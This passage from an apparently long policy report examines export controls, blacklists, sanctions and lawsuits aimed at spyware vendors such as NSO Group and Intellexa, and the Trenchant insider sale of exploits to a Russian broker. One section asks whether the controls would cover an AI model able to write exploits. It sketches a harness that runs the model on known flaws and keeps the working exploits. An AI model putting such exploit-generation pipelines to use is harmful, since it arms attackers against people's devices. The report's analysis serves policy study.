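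The 2017 text removed the problem by excluding vulnerability disclosure from the control on technology. BIS's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022) confirm that the current American rule lets her send the flaw, the exploit and the notes without a licence. The notes would be exempt even if the recipient were a Chinese government agency responsible for fixing the flaw. A separate tool for delivering the exploit would not be exempt, because the exemption for government recipients covers only technology.

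If she sells the same package to an Italian spyware vendor, the notes need a licence, because the vendor does not intend to fix the flaw and she knows that its customers will use the exploit without permission. Under the FAQs, however, these entries do not cover unpublished, ready-to-run exploits. An American broker could therefore avoid their licence requirement by selling the exploit without the notes, although rules on military items, sanctions or the Entity List might still stop the sale.

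The American version of the controls restricts information about how to build an exploit more tightly than the exploit itself. It protects researchers who disclose vulnerabilities and leaves brokers who trade in single exploits most of their freedom.

### Hacking Team and FinFisher

Vendors of complete spyware systems are the entry's clearest targets, and two European cases show what licensing could do to them.

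Italy gave Hacking Team a global licence in 2015, a single authorisation that covered sales to many countries. The Italian government revoked it in spring 2016, after the company's leaked emails revealed customers with poor human rights records. Hacking Team then had to seek approval for each sale outside the EU. It stayed in business and became Memento Labs after a change of ownership in 2019.

The product and the legal entry changed little between 2015 and 2016. The main difference was that the public knew more about the customers, which suggests that the first review either missed the risk or accepted it. Revocation made sales slower and less certain, but there is little sign that it reduced the overall supply of spyware.

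The case against FinFisher had a larger effect. In 2019 campaign groups filed a criminal complaint accusing the Munich company of supplying spyware to Turkey without a licence. Prosecutors searched its offices in 2020, the company became insolvent in 2022, and in 2023 prosecutors charged four former managers with illegal exports. They could not have brought those charges without a licence requirement. But the case depended on outside researchers finding the spyware in use, and the charges came about six years after it was used.

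### What the European figures show

The EU publishes some licensing data. Bromley and Maletta collected the figures up to 2022, and the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore reported those for 2024.

| Year | Intrusion-software systems | Phone interception equipment |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 7 | 98 |
| 2016 | 25 | 111 |
| 2017 | 16 | 168 |
| 2018 | 13 | 127 |
| 2019 | 8 | 31 |
| 2020 | 10 | 24 |
| 2021 | 11 | 96 |
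| 2022 (applications) | 20 | 216 |
| 2024 (applications) | 18 | 233 |

The figures up to 2021 count licences granted, while the last two rows count applications, so the change in what is counted may explain part of the rise after 2021.

The best evidence of restraint comes from 2017, when EU governments refused 13 licences for intrusion-software systems and granted 16. The refusal rate was about 45%, compared with about 11% for phone interception equipment (20 refused, 168 granted). These are small numbers from a single year, so they can't establish a pattern. They also don't show whether buyers affected by the refusals then bought elsewhere.

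The totals are surprisingly low. SIPRI's map shows 16 spyware makers in EU countries, so the 20 applications in 2022 were little more than one per company, and some of those may have been for advanced penetration-testing tools. The low totals may be partly because a single licence can cover several deliveries and only 14 member states supplied data for 2022, but unlicensed exports could also contribute. Outsiders cannot check whether they do, because the published figures do not link a licence to both its product and its destination.

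A licence doesn't mean the buyer was safe. Bromley and Maletta cite the Greek government's admission that it licensed the export of Predator spyware to Madagascar. They also point out that companies can move these products between EU countries without the licence that the most sensitive dual-use items require. An exporter could therefore look for the most lenient licensing authority.

The EU tried to close some of these gaps in 2021 with a new dual-use regulation. Article 5 lets a government require a licence to export a surveillance product that is not on the control list but may be intended for repression or serious human rights violations. An exporter that learns of such an intended use must notify the authorities.

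### What licensing can and cannot reach

*Applying Export Controls to Transfers of Commercial Cyber Intrusion Capabilities* (Bromley and Brockmann, 2026) found no reports of any government or company using the Article 5 power by March 2026. The SIPRI guide, which was funded by the British Foreign Office and draws on interviews with officials and companies, suggests that the article's narrow wording may explain why. Some governments have preferred the blunter method of requiring authorisation for unlisted surveillance products. Ten EU states now do this, up from five in October 2024, according to Wikborg Rein.

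The guide makes a reasonable case that licensing is still useful. An application tells a government who is selling what to whom, which is otherwise hard to learn in this trade. Officials can refuse a sale, forbid the buyer to pass the product on, and warn other governments about a refusal. But the guide also identifies large areas that licensing reaches poorly or not at all:

- **Services.** A hacker for hire can break into a target's computer and send the customer only the stolen data, so no listed item crosses a border. The controls cover some technical assistance, but not routine support.
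- **Cloud access.** Governments disagree on whether a foreign customer who uses software on a server, without downloading it, has received an export. They also disagree on who the exporter would be.
- **Private buyers.** The EU's human rights test applies to sales to armed forces, security forces and similar bodies. A sale to a private company might escape it, which matters in a trade that relies on resellers.
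- **Single exploits.** Some governments hold that the entry covers exploits unless they are part of vulnerability disclosure, and a company that sells exploits told SIPRI the same. This conflicts with the American FAQs. The same sale could therefore need a licence in one member country and not in another.

Enforcement is also difficult. Small states may have no official who can judge whether a product meets the technical definition, and no embassy in the buyer's country. Many vendors avoid the industry events where licensing officials explain the rules. In many countries an exporter can challenge a refusal in court, where the government may have to show a risk that the product would contribute to abuse. This risk is harder to show for software than for weapons, because a hacked phone is less directly linked to the abuse that follows, such as an arrest.

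### The encryption precedent

The United States had already tried to control widely used software through export law. Until 1996 it classed encryption tools as munitions and limited the strength of the versions companies could sell abroad. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015), a history from a think tank that favours strong encryption, describes the aim as delaying the spread of encryption overseas.

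Many companies responded by exporting weaker products, and others stayed out of foreign markets. Customers abroad could still get strong encryption from foreign suppliers. President Clinton moved most commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's list in 1996, and in September 1999 his administration lifted nearly all restrictions on retail products.

Export controls on encryption may have given intelligence agencies some extra time, though this is hard to measure from public sources. The harm to defenders is clearer, since foreign customers received weaker protection. Spyware is easier to control than encryption because it has few makers and few legitimate buyers. A general-purpose AI model is more like encryption in this respect, because it has a mass market and many of the people who want it are trying to protect systems.

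### Would the entry cover an AI model?

Claude Mythos Preview can write working exploits, so one could describe it as software for the "generation" of intrusion software. The entry has included that word since 2013. But it covers only software "specially designed or modified" for that purpose, and a general-purpose model also writes business software, translates documents and answers questions.

The American FAQs date from 2022 and do not discuss general-purpose AI models that can write exploits, but their examples suggest that the controls do not cover such models. One example is a commercial tool built to deliver jailbreaking exploits to phones. The FAQs also describe much penetration-testing software as specially designed to deliver and control intrusion software. Both kinds of product are mainly for exploitation. Under American regulations, coverage also depends on whether development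 gave a product properties "peculiarly responsible" for the listed function, and software developed for general purposes is excluded. A model that learned to write exploits as a by-product of learning to program would probably fall outside the entry.

The answer is less clear if a developer deliberately trains a model on exploit-writing tasks. A regulator could argue that the developer has modified the model for generating intrusion software, even if those tasks were a small part of its training. The argument would be stronger for a version tuned for security work. Perversely, a version made for defenders could therefore be more likely to need a licence than the general model it came from.

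The entry fits the software around a model better than the model itself. Someone could write a program that feeds known flaws to a model, tests the exploits it returns and keeps the ones that work. That program would be specially designed for generating intrusion software. But it would be fairly easy to replace, since Anthropic's own tests needed little more than a container and a paragraph-long prompt. Requiring a licence for the program would leave the model, the scarce part of the system, uncontrolled.

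Even a model that met the definition might not be subject to the controls. BIS's FAQs state that running penetration-testing software from a server in the United States is not an export. A developer could make the same argument about a model that foreign customers use over the internet, though BIS was addressing a tester running his own tools for a client. WorldECR (2025) reports that states differ in how they treat such cloud services. An open-weight model would probably fall outside the American rule, which does not apply to published software.

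The control on technology might apply more broadly. If a model gives a foreign user unpublished instructions for building an exploit, those instructions could need a licence even though the model doesn't. The ACE exception would cover many such users, but the developer would have to know who they were and have no reason to suspect misuse. The entry wasn't written for a seller that answers millions of questions a day, and it is unclear whether the developer or the user would count as the exporter.

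Governments could remove the words "specially designed" and control any software that can generate intrusion software. That would cover every good coding model, and perhaps ordinary programming tools, which would revive the objections of 2015 on a larger scale. When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, it targeted particular models and, as *Policy Pulse* noted, published no technical threshold.

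## NSO Group and Intellexa under blacklists, sanctions and lawsuits

A government that struggles to describe spyware in a control list can instead name the companies that sell it. The United States has done this to NSO Group, an Israeli company that makes the phone spyware Pegasus, and Intellexa, a group of companies in several countries that sells a similar product called Predator. NSO has been on an American trade blacklist since 2021 and has lost a lawsuit to WhatsApp. Intellexa has faced American financial sanctions since 2024, and a Greek court has convicted its founder. Investigators still found Predator in use in 2025 and Pegasus in 2026.

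### What each measure takes from a firm

A spyware vendor needs suppliers, banks, investors, staff who can travel, and customers. Each measure attacks some of these and leaves the others alone.

| Measure | What it cuts off | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List (Commerce Department) | American goods, software and technology | Investment, bank accounts and sales to foreign governments |
| Financial sanctions (Treasury) | Assets in the United States and dealings with Americans | Business that avoids Americans and the dollar |
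| Visa restrictions (State Department) | Travel to the United States by people in the trade and their close families | The company itself |
| 2023 purchasing order (White House) | Many sales to federal agencies | Sales to foreign governments and to state or local police |
| Lawsuit by a technology company | Damages, and use of the company's service if a court forbids it | Attacks through other companies' products |

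The Entity List restricts exports to NSO from the United States. An exporter needs a licence, and the Commerce Department starts from the presumption that it will refuse one. *United States Makes Efforts to Curb Misuse of Surveillance Technology* (2022), a law journal note, describes the listing more loosely as a ban on these exports. The rule covers ordinary items such as computers, as well as exploits from American researchers. It does not freeze money or stop Americans investing, but lenders and possible buyers may treat a listing as a warning.

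Treasury sanctions are harsher. They bar Americans from doing business with a sanctioned person or with any company at least half owned by sanctioned people. Foreign banks tend to refuse these customers too, because most dollar payments pass through American banks.

The executive order that President Biden signed in March 2023 targets demand for commercial spyware. It bars federal agencies from operational use of products that pose significant security risks to the United States or significant risks of improper use by foreign governments. An agency must consider, for example, whether anyone has used the product against Americans. The order lets vendors reduce the risk by cancelling contracts with abusive customers, which gives firms that want American business a reason to drop those customers. Agencies can still buy spyware that they judge not to pose these risks.

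### NSO on the Entity List

Israel was already licensing NSO's exports when the United States blacklisted the company. In a November 2023 letter to the US Secretary of State, NSO stressed that Israel treats Pegasus as a "defense article" and that Israeli regulators assess human rights risks themselves (quoted in The Intercept, 2023). NSO meant this to reassure Washington, but it also means the abuses that led to the blacklisting happened under a licensing system.

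The Commerce Department added NSO to the Entity List in November 2021, together with Candiru, another Israeli spyware vendor, and two companies from Russia and Singapore. Responsible Statecraft's *Israel lobbies hard to get controversial spy firm off US blacklist* (2021) reports that Israel's defence ministry said it would press the Biden administration over the decision. Later that month the Israeli newspaper Calcalist reported that the ministry had cut the number of countries to which Israeli companies could sell cyber products from 102 to 37, removing Saudi Arabia, Mexico and Morocco among others. If the report is right, the listing may have changed who could buy these products mainly by prompting Israel to tighten its export rules, although outsiders can't easily check how long the shorter list lasted.

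The listing also damaged NSO's finances. *Rep. Summer Lee Demands Answers from Dept. of Commerce*, a May 2026 statement from the Democratic representative's office, describes a "severe financial decline" after the listing. The credit rating agency Moody's warned in November 2021 that NSO was at growing risk of defaulting on about $500 million of debt. In 2022 the company cut about 100 jobs, and its chief executive, Shalev Hulio, stepped down. NSO's already heavy debts and a large investigation into Pegasus that newspapers published in July 2021 also contributed to these problems.

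NSO has been trying to get off the list ever since. The Intercept found that in May 2022 a Commerce official asked the company's lobbyists for permission to send questions directly to Israeli officials. In November 2023, a month after Hamas attacked Israel, NSO asked for an urgent meeting with the Secretary of State and presented Pegasus as a tool against terrorists. The Knight Institute's *The Biden Administration Should Continue Rebuffing NSO Group's Latest Lobbying Efforts* called this an attempt to exploit the crisis. The lobbying didn't work, but it is decent evidence that the listing hurts NSO, because a company has little reason to spend heavily on escaping a harmless restriction.

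### WhatsApp's lawsuit

WhatsApp sued NSO in October 2019 for using WhatsApp's servers to deliver Pegasus to more than 1,400 people in 20 countries, according to Access Now. NSO had reverse-engineered WhatsApp's code and built a modified version of the app to send the spyware through those servers, according to evidence that the trial judge, Phyllis Hamilton, described in a passage quoted in *WhatsApp disrupted spear phishing attempts, asks court to hold NSO in contempt*.

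Hamilton ruled in December 2024 that NSO had broken the main American anti-hacking law, a similar California law, and its contract with WhatsApp. She also penalised NSO for refusing to hand over evidence. EPIC's *NSO Group Liable Under CFAA for Hacking WhatsApp Servers* attributes Apple's decision to drop a similar suit to such refusals. In its filing, Apple also cited the risk that the case would expose its security information.

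The financial penalty for NSO was much smaller than the jury's verdict suggested. In May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp $444,719 in compensation and about $167 million in punitive damages. That October Hamilton found the punitive award, about 376 times the compensation, excessive (Kovacs, 2025, *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million*). She limited it to nine times the compensation, or $4,002,471, which brought the final judgment to $4,447,190 (Mealey's, 2025, *Stay Of Injunction Pending Appeal Denied In Meta Fraud Suit*). The compensation was low because it covered what WhatsApp had spent on responding to the attack, not the harm to the people whose phones NSO's customers had searched.

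The same ruling permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp's users (CyberScoop's *Judge forbids NSO Group from targeting WhatsApp users*). NSO had warned that such an order could "force NSO out of business" (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *NSO Group appeals order requiring it to stop targeting WhatsApp*). Pegasus accounted for all of the company's sales in 2025. In November, NSO appealed the findings on liability, the injunction and the damages. In December, Hamilton refused to suspend the injunction during the appeal because NSO had not made a strong showing that it would win on liability (MLex's *NSO loses bid to stay US injunction against installing Pegaus spyware* (2025)). The appeal was still pending in May 2026, when Access Now asked the appeals court to keep the injunction (*Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026)).

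NSO has not gone out of business, and it had an obvious reason to exaggerate that danger when it was asking a court for relief. The injunction protects only WhatsApp, which Meta owns. NSO's chief executive confirmed in testimony cited in Meta's *Fighting Spyware* (2026) that the company also looks for other ways into phones. Meta lists browsers and operating systems among the targets. NSO said after the ruling that the order did not apply to its government customers.

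The injunction has also been hard to enforce. In June 2026 Meta reported that it had disrupted NSO-linked attempts to lure WhatsApp users to malicious websites and had removed NSO test accounts. It asked Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt. On 16 October she refused, because WhatsApp had not supplied "clear and convincing evidence" and had relied entirely on one of Meta's security engineers. She said WhatsApp "took a calculated risk" by limiting the detail it provided (Smalley, 2026, *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*). The ruling does not establish that NSO obeyed the injunction, but it shows a difficulty for any defender who goes to court, since detailed proof of an attack may teach the attacker how to avoid detection next time.

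### NSO's American owners

Investors led by the Hollywood producer Robert Simonds bought NSO in 2025 for an undisclosed price, according to TechSpot's *Pegasus creator NSO Group reboots under new ownership*. David Friedman, a former American ambassador to Israel, became executive chairman. The chief executive, Yaron Shohat, stepped down in early 2026, and Omri Lavie, a founder and former majority owner, left.

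Tech Policy Press' *Will NSO's US Lobbying Pay Off Under Trump* interprets these changes as a strategy for getting off the Entity List, and suggests that American ownership could make the listing redundant because the list covers only foreign companies. That seems too strong, because although an American parent company would fall outside the list, its Israeli subsidiary would still be on it, and even the parent would need a licence to send the subsidiary controlled technology. American ownership also puts more of the business within reach of American courts. NSO is more likely to benefit politically, because officials may find it easier to remove an American-owned company from the list.

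NSO also presents itself as reformed. In its latest transparency report, the company promises to respect human rights. But *Critics pan spyware maker NSO's transparency claims* points out that the report, unlike earlier editions, omits how many customers NSO rejected, investigated, suspended or dropped over abuses. Officials would need those figures to judge whether the company has changed.

Meta still described NSO as blacklisted in June 2026, and NSO's Pegasus spyware is still in use. The Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, examines the phones of people who suspect an infection. Its report *Targeting Democracy* (2026) found with high confidence that someone had used Pegasus in 2026 to hack Vladan Đokić, the rector of the University of Belgrade and a prominent supporter of Serbia's student protest movement. *Pegasus, NoviSpy variant spyware found on devices of Serbian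 activists* (Starks, 2026) reports that this was the first Pegasus infection of 2026 that the group had confirmed by examining a phone.

### Intellexa's companies

Messieh (2024), in *Markets matter*, an Atlantic Council study, describes Intellexa as a complex web of holding companies and vendors. When the US Treasury sanctioned the group in 2024, it set out what the main companies did:

- Cytrox AD, in North Macedonia, developed Predator. A Hungarian company, Cytrox Holdings, had developed it earlier.
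- Intellexa S.A., in Greece, exported the group's surveillance tools.
- Thalestris, in Ireland, held the rights to distribute Predator and processed payments for other parts of the group.
- Aliada Group, in the British Virgin Islands, enabled transactions worth tens of millions of dollars.

With this structure, an official in one country might see only the part of a sale that took place there. The structure also let the group choose which country to export from. The Entity List names individual companies, so a group like this can respond to a listing by moving work to a company that isn't listed.

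The Commerce Department blacklisted four Intellexa companies in July 2023. Treasury then sanctioned the people behind them. Sanctions on individuals are harder to avoid by setting up a new company. In March 2024, Treasury sanctioned Intellexa's founder, Tal Dilian, a former commander in Israeli military intelligence, along with Sara Hamou and five companies. In September, it sanctioned another company, Aliada, and five more people, including Merom Harpaz and Andrea Gambazzi.

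On 30 December 2025 Treasury removed Hamou, Harpaz and Gambazzi from its sanctions list. Insurance Journal's *US Lifts Sanctions on Trio Accused of Work on 'Predator' Spyware* (2026) describes this as a partial reversal of the first American sanctions over the alleged misuse of spyware. Treasury's announcement gave no reason, but the department told Reuters that the removal was part of its normal administrative process after a request for reconsideration, and that the three had taken steps to separate themselves from Intellexa (The Hacker News, *US Treasury Lifts Sanctions on Three*, 2025).

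If so, the sanctions worked as intended, by making people unwilling to keep working for such a firm. But Treasury published no evidence of the separation, so outsiders can't tell whether it happened or whether Treasury decided to go easier on the industry. Dilian and the companies stayed on the list.

### The Greek convictions

On 26 February 2026 a Greek court convicted Dilian and three other executives linked to Intellexa of illegally accessing computer systems, violating personal data and breaching the secrecy of telecommunications. They face up to eight years in prison. The case concerned the use of Predator in Greece against targets including the journalist Thanasis Koukakis, who waited almost five years for the ruling (Rijtano, 2026, *Spied on by governments with Israeli spyware*).

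Meta calls the Greek case the first criminal conviction of spyware company executives anywhere, and credits forensic work and reporting by civil society. In Germany, prosecutors charged FinFisher's managers with exporting without a licence, whereas the Greek court convicted Intellexa's executives over the hacking itself. An export licence would protect a vendor from the first kind of charge but not the second, so the Greek case may worry other vendors more.

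The court case did less to deter customers, because it convicted people who sold Predator but no official who might have chosen the targets. The Greek government denies using Predator. Victims elsewhere in Europe have had even less success, and Paganini (2026), in *Predator, Pegasus and Graphite*, describes governments using national security to shield their surveillance from scrutiny. In 2023 the European Parliament recommended stronger safeguards for victims, a fund for their legal costs and free technical help. Rijtano found that none of this was in place three years later.

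### Predator after the sanctions

Recorded Future, a company that tracks hacking infrastructure, saw less activity on the servers that deliver Predator after researchers exposed them and Treasury imposed sanctions in early 2024. By September it had found new servers, which the operators had arranged to make it harder to tell which country was using them. The disruption therefore seems to have lasted only months, and the exposure caused some of it.

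Google's threat researchers reported in December 2025 that Intellexa was still obtaining and using new exploits. Of the roughly 70 zero-days they had documented since 2021, they attributed 15 to Intellexa. They also warned several hundred account holders in countries including Pakistan, Egypt and Saudi Arabia that Intellexa's customers had targeted them. Amnesty International described an attempt in 2025 to infect the phone of a human rights lawyer from Pakistan's Balochistan province.

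Some of this activity could involve software that customers bought before the sanctions. But phone makers keep fixing the flaws this software relies on, so someone must still have been supplying customers with new exploits.

### The United States as a customer

American agencies wanted the same products that other parts of the government were trying to restrict. The New York Times reported in 2022 that the FBI had bought a Pegasus licence in 2019 for testing and decided two years later not to use it. In 2023 the newspaper reported that a government contractor had signed a deal for another NSO product for locating phones, five days after Washington announced the blacklisting. The contractor was working for the FBI, which said the contractor had used the tool without telling the bureau.

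The defence contractor L3Harris tried to buy NSO's technology in 2022. According to the Times, it told NSO that American intelligence officials quietly supported the plan. L3Harris ended the talks after the White House objected.

After the purchasing order, American demand for spyware moved from one vendor to another. In September 2024 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) signed a $2 million contract with Paragon, an Israeli company that makes the spyware Graphite. The White House paused the contract to check that it complied with the order, and ICE lifted the pause in August 2025. By then an American investment firm owned Paragon, and WhatsApp had notified roughly 90 people, including journalists, that Graphite had targeted them. Buying from Paragon may have been lawful, since the order allows agencies to buy products that pass its test.

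NSO wants to meet some of that demand. It has argued in court that an American police or intelligence agency may foreseeably use Pegasus, and Lee's office takes this as a sign that NSO wants federal contracts. Lee describes the Trump administration as "broadly receptive" to commercial spyware. She opposes the administration, but ICE's decision on Paragon is consistent with her description.

At a congressional hearing in 2022, a Citizen Lab researcher testified that Oregon's public employee pension fund held the largest stake in NSO's majority owner (Responsible Statecraft (2022)). So some of the retirement savings of Oregon's public employees were invested, through that owner, in a company the US government had blacklisted.

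### Two measures of the whole market

Anyone who follows only two firms could miss a shift to others. Two sources cover the wider market, but neither counts attacks.

The Atlantic Council maps the companies and people behind spyware. The first edition, Messieh's *Mythical Beasts and where to find them* (2024), linked 435 entities in 42 countries. Roberts and colleagues updated the map in September 2025, bringing the total to 561 entities in 46 countries. They counted 31 American investors, up from 11 in the first edition, which made the United States the largest source of investors in the data.

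An entity in this map can be a vendor, a supplier, an investor, a holding company or an individual. A vendor that splits itself into five companies to escape sanctions adds four entries without selling anything more. Part of the increase between editions also comes from researchers finding older companies they had missed. The map is good evidence that American investors did not abandon the industry after 2021, but it can't show how many phones were hacked.

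The second source is Apple, which warns iPhone owners when it detects signs of a spyware attack on them. In October 2026 it sent warnings to people in 99 countries, bringing the number of countries it has ever covered to more than 150, as Starks (2026), in *Apple notifications alert victims in 99 countries about mercenary spyware infections*, reports. The number of countries says little about the number of attacks, because one target and a thousand targets in the same country count equally. The warnings also:

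- go to people whom Apple believes someone targeted, and Apple does not claim that every attack succeeded
- cover only iPhones, and only attacks that Apple managed to detect, so better detection would produce more warnings even if attacks stayed level
- do not name the vendor, so an increase could come from firms that no government has sanctioned.

A researcher at the Citizen Lab cautioned that people who received no warning may still have spyware on their phones. But the warnings show that spyware is still used in many parts of the world after five years of American pressure.

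### Did the pressure work?

NSO provides the best evidence that these measures had an effect. After the United States put NSO on the Entity List, the company cut jobs and began years of lobbying, and L3Harris gave up its plan to buy NSO's technology when the White House objected. Israel reportedly shortened its list of permitted customers within weeks of the listing. If Treasury is right about the three people it removed from its sanctions list, sanctions also led some staff to cut ties with Intellexa. Since 2023, a firm that wants to sell to the American government has also had to consider how its other customers behave.

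There is also substantial evidence that the trade merely moved. Hulio left NSO, and *After Pegasus Was Blacklisted, Its CEO Swore Off Spyware* (Gee, 2024) reports that he became involved in several cybersecurity ventures with former colleagues. At least one of these ventures sells defensive products, so skilled people changing employers does not always mean that spyware has a new seller. Candiru joined the Entity List on the same day as NSO, yet *AdFection Zero-Click Spyware Attack Hits Al Jazeera* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) reports that the Citizen Lab traced infections with Candiru's spyware at the broadcaster to targeted advertisements. The Citizen Lab also found, in *Espionage Against the European Parliament* (2026), that someone had used Pegasus to hack Stelios Kouloglou while he sat on the Parliament's committee investigating spyware, which began work after NSO was blacklisted.

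The Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *Cyber mercenaries*, a statement from a group of technology companies, concludes that efforts so far have not slowed the market's growth. The group wants governments to do more, so it has some incentive to understate what those efforts have achieved, but no public evidence clearly contradicts its conclusion. Nobody can observe how large the market would have become without these measures. Demand for spyware was growing throughout, so the measures could have kept sales lower than they would otherwise have been even though total sales rose.

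The blacklists, sanctions and lawsuits probably changed who owned, financed and staffed NSO Group and Intellexa, and for a time which governments could buy from them. There is little sign that they reduced the overall supply of spyware. They worked best when several countries' decisions reinforced each other, as when Israel tightened its licensing after the American blacklisting, and became less effective when American agencies and investors returned to the spyware market.

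The blacklists, sanctions and lawsuits burdened defenders much less than the first Wassenaar text would have. A rule that names NSO does not require a researcher in Boston to get a licence before she reports a bug to a German company. The main burden fell on WhatsApp and Apple, which had to decide how much of what they knew about attackers to reveal in court.

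## How exploits leak from trusted holders

Licences, blacklists and sanctions can influence whom a seller chooses to supply, but they do much less to stop an exploit from leaving a law-abiding holder without its consent. Between 2022 and 2025, a manager at Trenchant, an American contractor that builds exploits for the United States and its close allies, sold eight exploits or components to a Russian broker. In 2025, an advanced set of iPhone exploits was found with a spyware customer, then with suspected Russian spies, and then with Chinese thieves.

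### The thefts at Trenchant

Trenchant belongs to L3Harris, the defence contractor that tried to buy NSO's technology in 2022. L3Harris formed it in 2018 from two Australian firms, Linchpin Labs and Azimuth Security. Azimuth had developed the San Bernardino iPhone exploit. Peter Williams worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency before joining one of Trenchant's predecessors by 2016, and he became Trenchant's general manager in October 2024.

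The company kept its exploits on a network with no internet connection. Williams had "super user" access to that network, which let him see all its data, activity and logs, according to Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*, an account by the journalist Kim Zetter based largely on court documents. He copied the exploits onto a portable drive and carried them out. He made his first sale two and a half years before his promotion to the top job, so the access he already had was enough for the thefts. His seniority mattered later, when the company searched for the thief.

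Williams approached the broker, Operation Zero, in April 2022 under the name John Taylor and signed a separate contract for each item. Prosecutors have not said publicly which products the exploits attack, and refer to them only by number. Three of the prices are known:

- Item 1, in April 2022: $240,000, with further payments once the buyer had confirmed that it worked.
- Item 2, in December 2023: $2 million.
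- Item 8, in June 2025: $500,000, of which $300,000 was due that month and the rest in two instalments.

As in Hacking Team's contracts, later payments depended on the exploit still working. Williams could also earn money for updates, and in one case he agreed to provide at least three months of support at $10,000 a month.

Operation Zero agreed to pay about $4 million under the eight contracts, which leaves roughly $250,000 each for the other five items. Williams received only about $1.3 million before the FBI caught him, so the average payment of $160,000 per exploit understates the agreed prices. According to court papers, the $2 million price was consistent with an offer the broker had advertised that September, so at least one advertised price was close to a contract price.

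Williams earned more than $2.25 million from Trenchant over the same years. He told the court that he had suffered from depression, burnout and financial difficulties, while prosecutors blamed a taste for luxury.

### An inquiry under the thief's supervision

In October 2024 the FBI told Trenchant that a foreign broker had some of its code. The company confirmed that a foreign broker was selling a component of one of its products, opened an inquiry, and chose Williams to oversee the investigator. Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* reports that the inquiry found no compromise of the secure network, except that a former employee had improperly gone online from an isolated device.

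In February 2025 Williams suspended a developer during a video call, and the company later dismissed him. Colleagues told the developer that the company suspected him of stealing exploits for Chrome. He denied it to the news site TechCrunch, saying he had worked only on iPhone exploits and had no access to those for Chrome. Prosecutors say Williams stood by while a subordinate took the blame for Williams's conduct. It is unclear whether Williams actively steered suspicion towards the developer.

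The FBI had meanwhile begun its own investigation. Williams delivered Item 8 to Operation Zero only days before he met agents on 2 July 2025. He told them the most likely explanation was that an insider had copied files onto an external device. On 6 August agents confronted him with his contracts and payment receipts, and he confessed.

### The sentence and the loss

On 24 February 2026, a federal judge sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison for two counts of theft of trade secrets. Prosecutors had asked for nine years. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* notes that he kept dealing with the broker even after the FBI had interviewed him. The threat of prison may still deter others, but this case is poor evidence that it does.

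The size of the loss is uncertain. Prosecutors put it at over $35 million in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*. That figure seems to come from Williams, who gave the FBI an estimate of about $35 million for Items 1 and 3 alone. Prosecutors sought the full amount in restitution, but in May 2026 the court ordered him to pay $10 million to Trenchant and L3Harris, on top of $1.3 million he already owed, as Zero Day reported.

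If Williams's estimate was about right, he sold very cheaply, since his contracts cannot have promised more than about $1.5 million for those two items together. Trenchant could sell the same tool to several governments over several years, and a thief has no development costs to recover.

None of these figures measures the harm to people whose devices were hacked with the stolen code. Prosecutors said the exploits were "likely used against numerous unsuspecting victims" but did not identify any.

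Williams's lawyer argued that the exploits were unclassified commercial products, which Trenchant could have sold to any customer without asking the government. The U.S. Department of Justice described them as meant only for the American government and select allies. Both could be true if the restriction was company policy and not a legal duty. The lawyer's argument could not clear Williams, because his crime was taking his employer's property. A researcher who wrote the same exploits at home and sold them to the same broker would not have committed that crime.

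### Sanctions on Operation Zero

The US government sanctioned the buyer, Operation Zero, on the day of the sentencing. Operation Zero is the trading name of Matrix LLC, a St Petersburg company owned by Sergey Zelenyuk, who has bought and sold exploits since 2021. The company does not tell software makers about the flaws it buys, and it lets customers use them for any purpose, including ransomware, according to American officials cited in The Record's *US sanctions Russian exploit broker for buying cyber tools stolen*.

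The Treasury used an existing executive order on malicious cyber activity to sanction seven people and companies. Besides Zelenyuk and Operation Zero, they were:

- Special Technology Services, a company in the United Arab Emirates that Zelenyuk controls
- Zelenyuk's assistant, Marina Vasanovich
- Advance Security Solutions, another exploit broker, and Azizjon Mamashoyev, who runs it from the Emirates and Uzbekistan
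- Oleg Kucherov, an alleged member of the Trickbot ransomware gang who had worked with Operation Zero.

OFAC's notice *Cyber-related Designations; CAATSA* (2026) marks Kucherov with a "secondary sanctions risk", meaning foreign firms could face sanctions for dealing with him.

The State Department sanctioned Zelenyuk and his two companies under a different law, which the government had never used before. U.S. Congress' *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022* (2023) requires sanctions when the President determines that three conditions hold:

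1. Someone committed a significant theft of trade secrets from an American person or company on or after 5 January 2023.
2. The theft has materially contributed to a significant threat to American national security, foreign policy or the economy, or is reasonably likely to cause one.
3. A foreign person or company knowingly took part in the theft or benefited from it. "Knowingly" covers what they should have known as well as what they did know.

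The third condition could change how brokers behave. It is unclear whether Operation Zero knew who "John Taylor" was or where he worked, and many brokers would rather not ask. A law that punishes buyers for what they should have known gives brokers a reason to find out where an exploit came from, at least if they care about access to American banks and customers.

The law's reach is narrow, though. Williams contracted to sell Item 1 in April 2022, so that theft probably happened too early for the law to cover it. The law expires in January 2030. It also doesn't cover a broker that buys from a researcher who owns the work.

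For a company, the law requires at least five penalties from a list of twelve. King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026), a law firm's analysis, lists the five that the State Department chose: a freeze on property, and bans on large loans from American banks, foreign exchange transactions, bank transfers and American investment. The Treasury's sanctions already barred Americans from doing business with Operation Zero, so the new law probably added little pressure on this broker, and it matters more as a precedent for use against others.

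The Treasury's sanctions now make it illegal for any American, including a researcher working at home, to sell to Operation Zero, whether or not the exploit is stolen. Russian customers have less to fear from the sanctions, and Operation Zero paid Williams in cryptocurrency, which it could send without a bank. Zelenyuk set up his company in the Emirates before Washington sanctioned him, and the State Department believes he did so partly to get around earlier sanctions on Russian bank accounts.

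### Coruna's three users

Court records describe how exploits left Trenchant but give little detail about where they went. By contrast, Google's threat researchers could see who was using Coruna, an iPhone exploit kit, but not how each user had obtained it.

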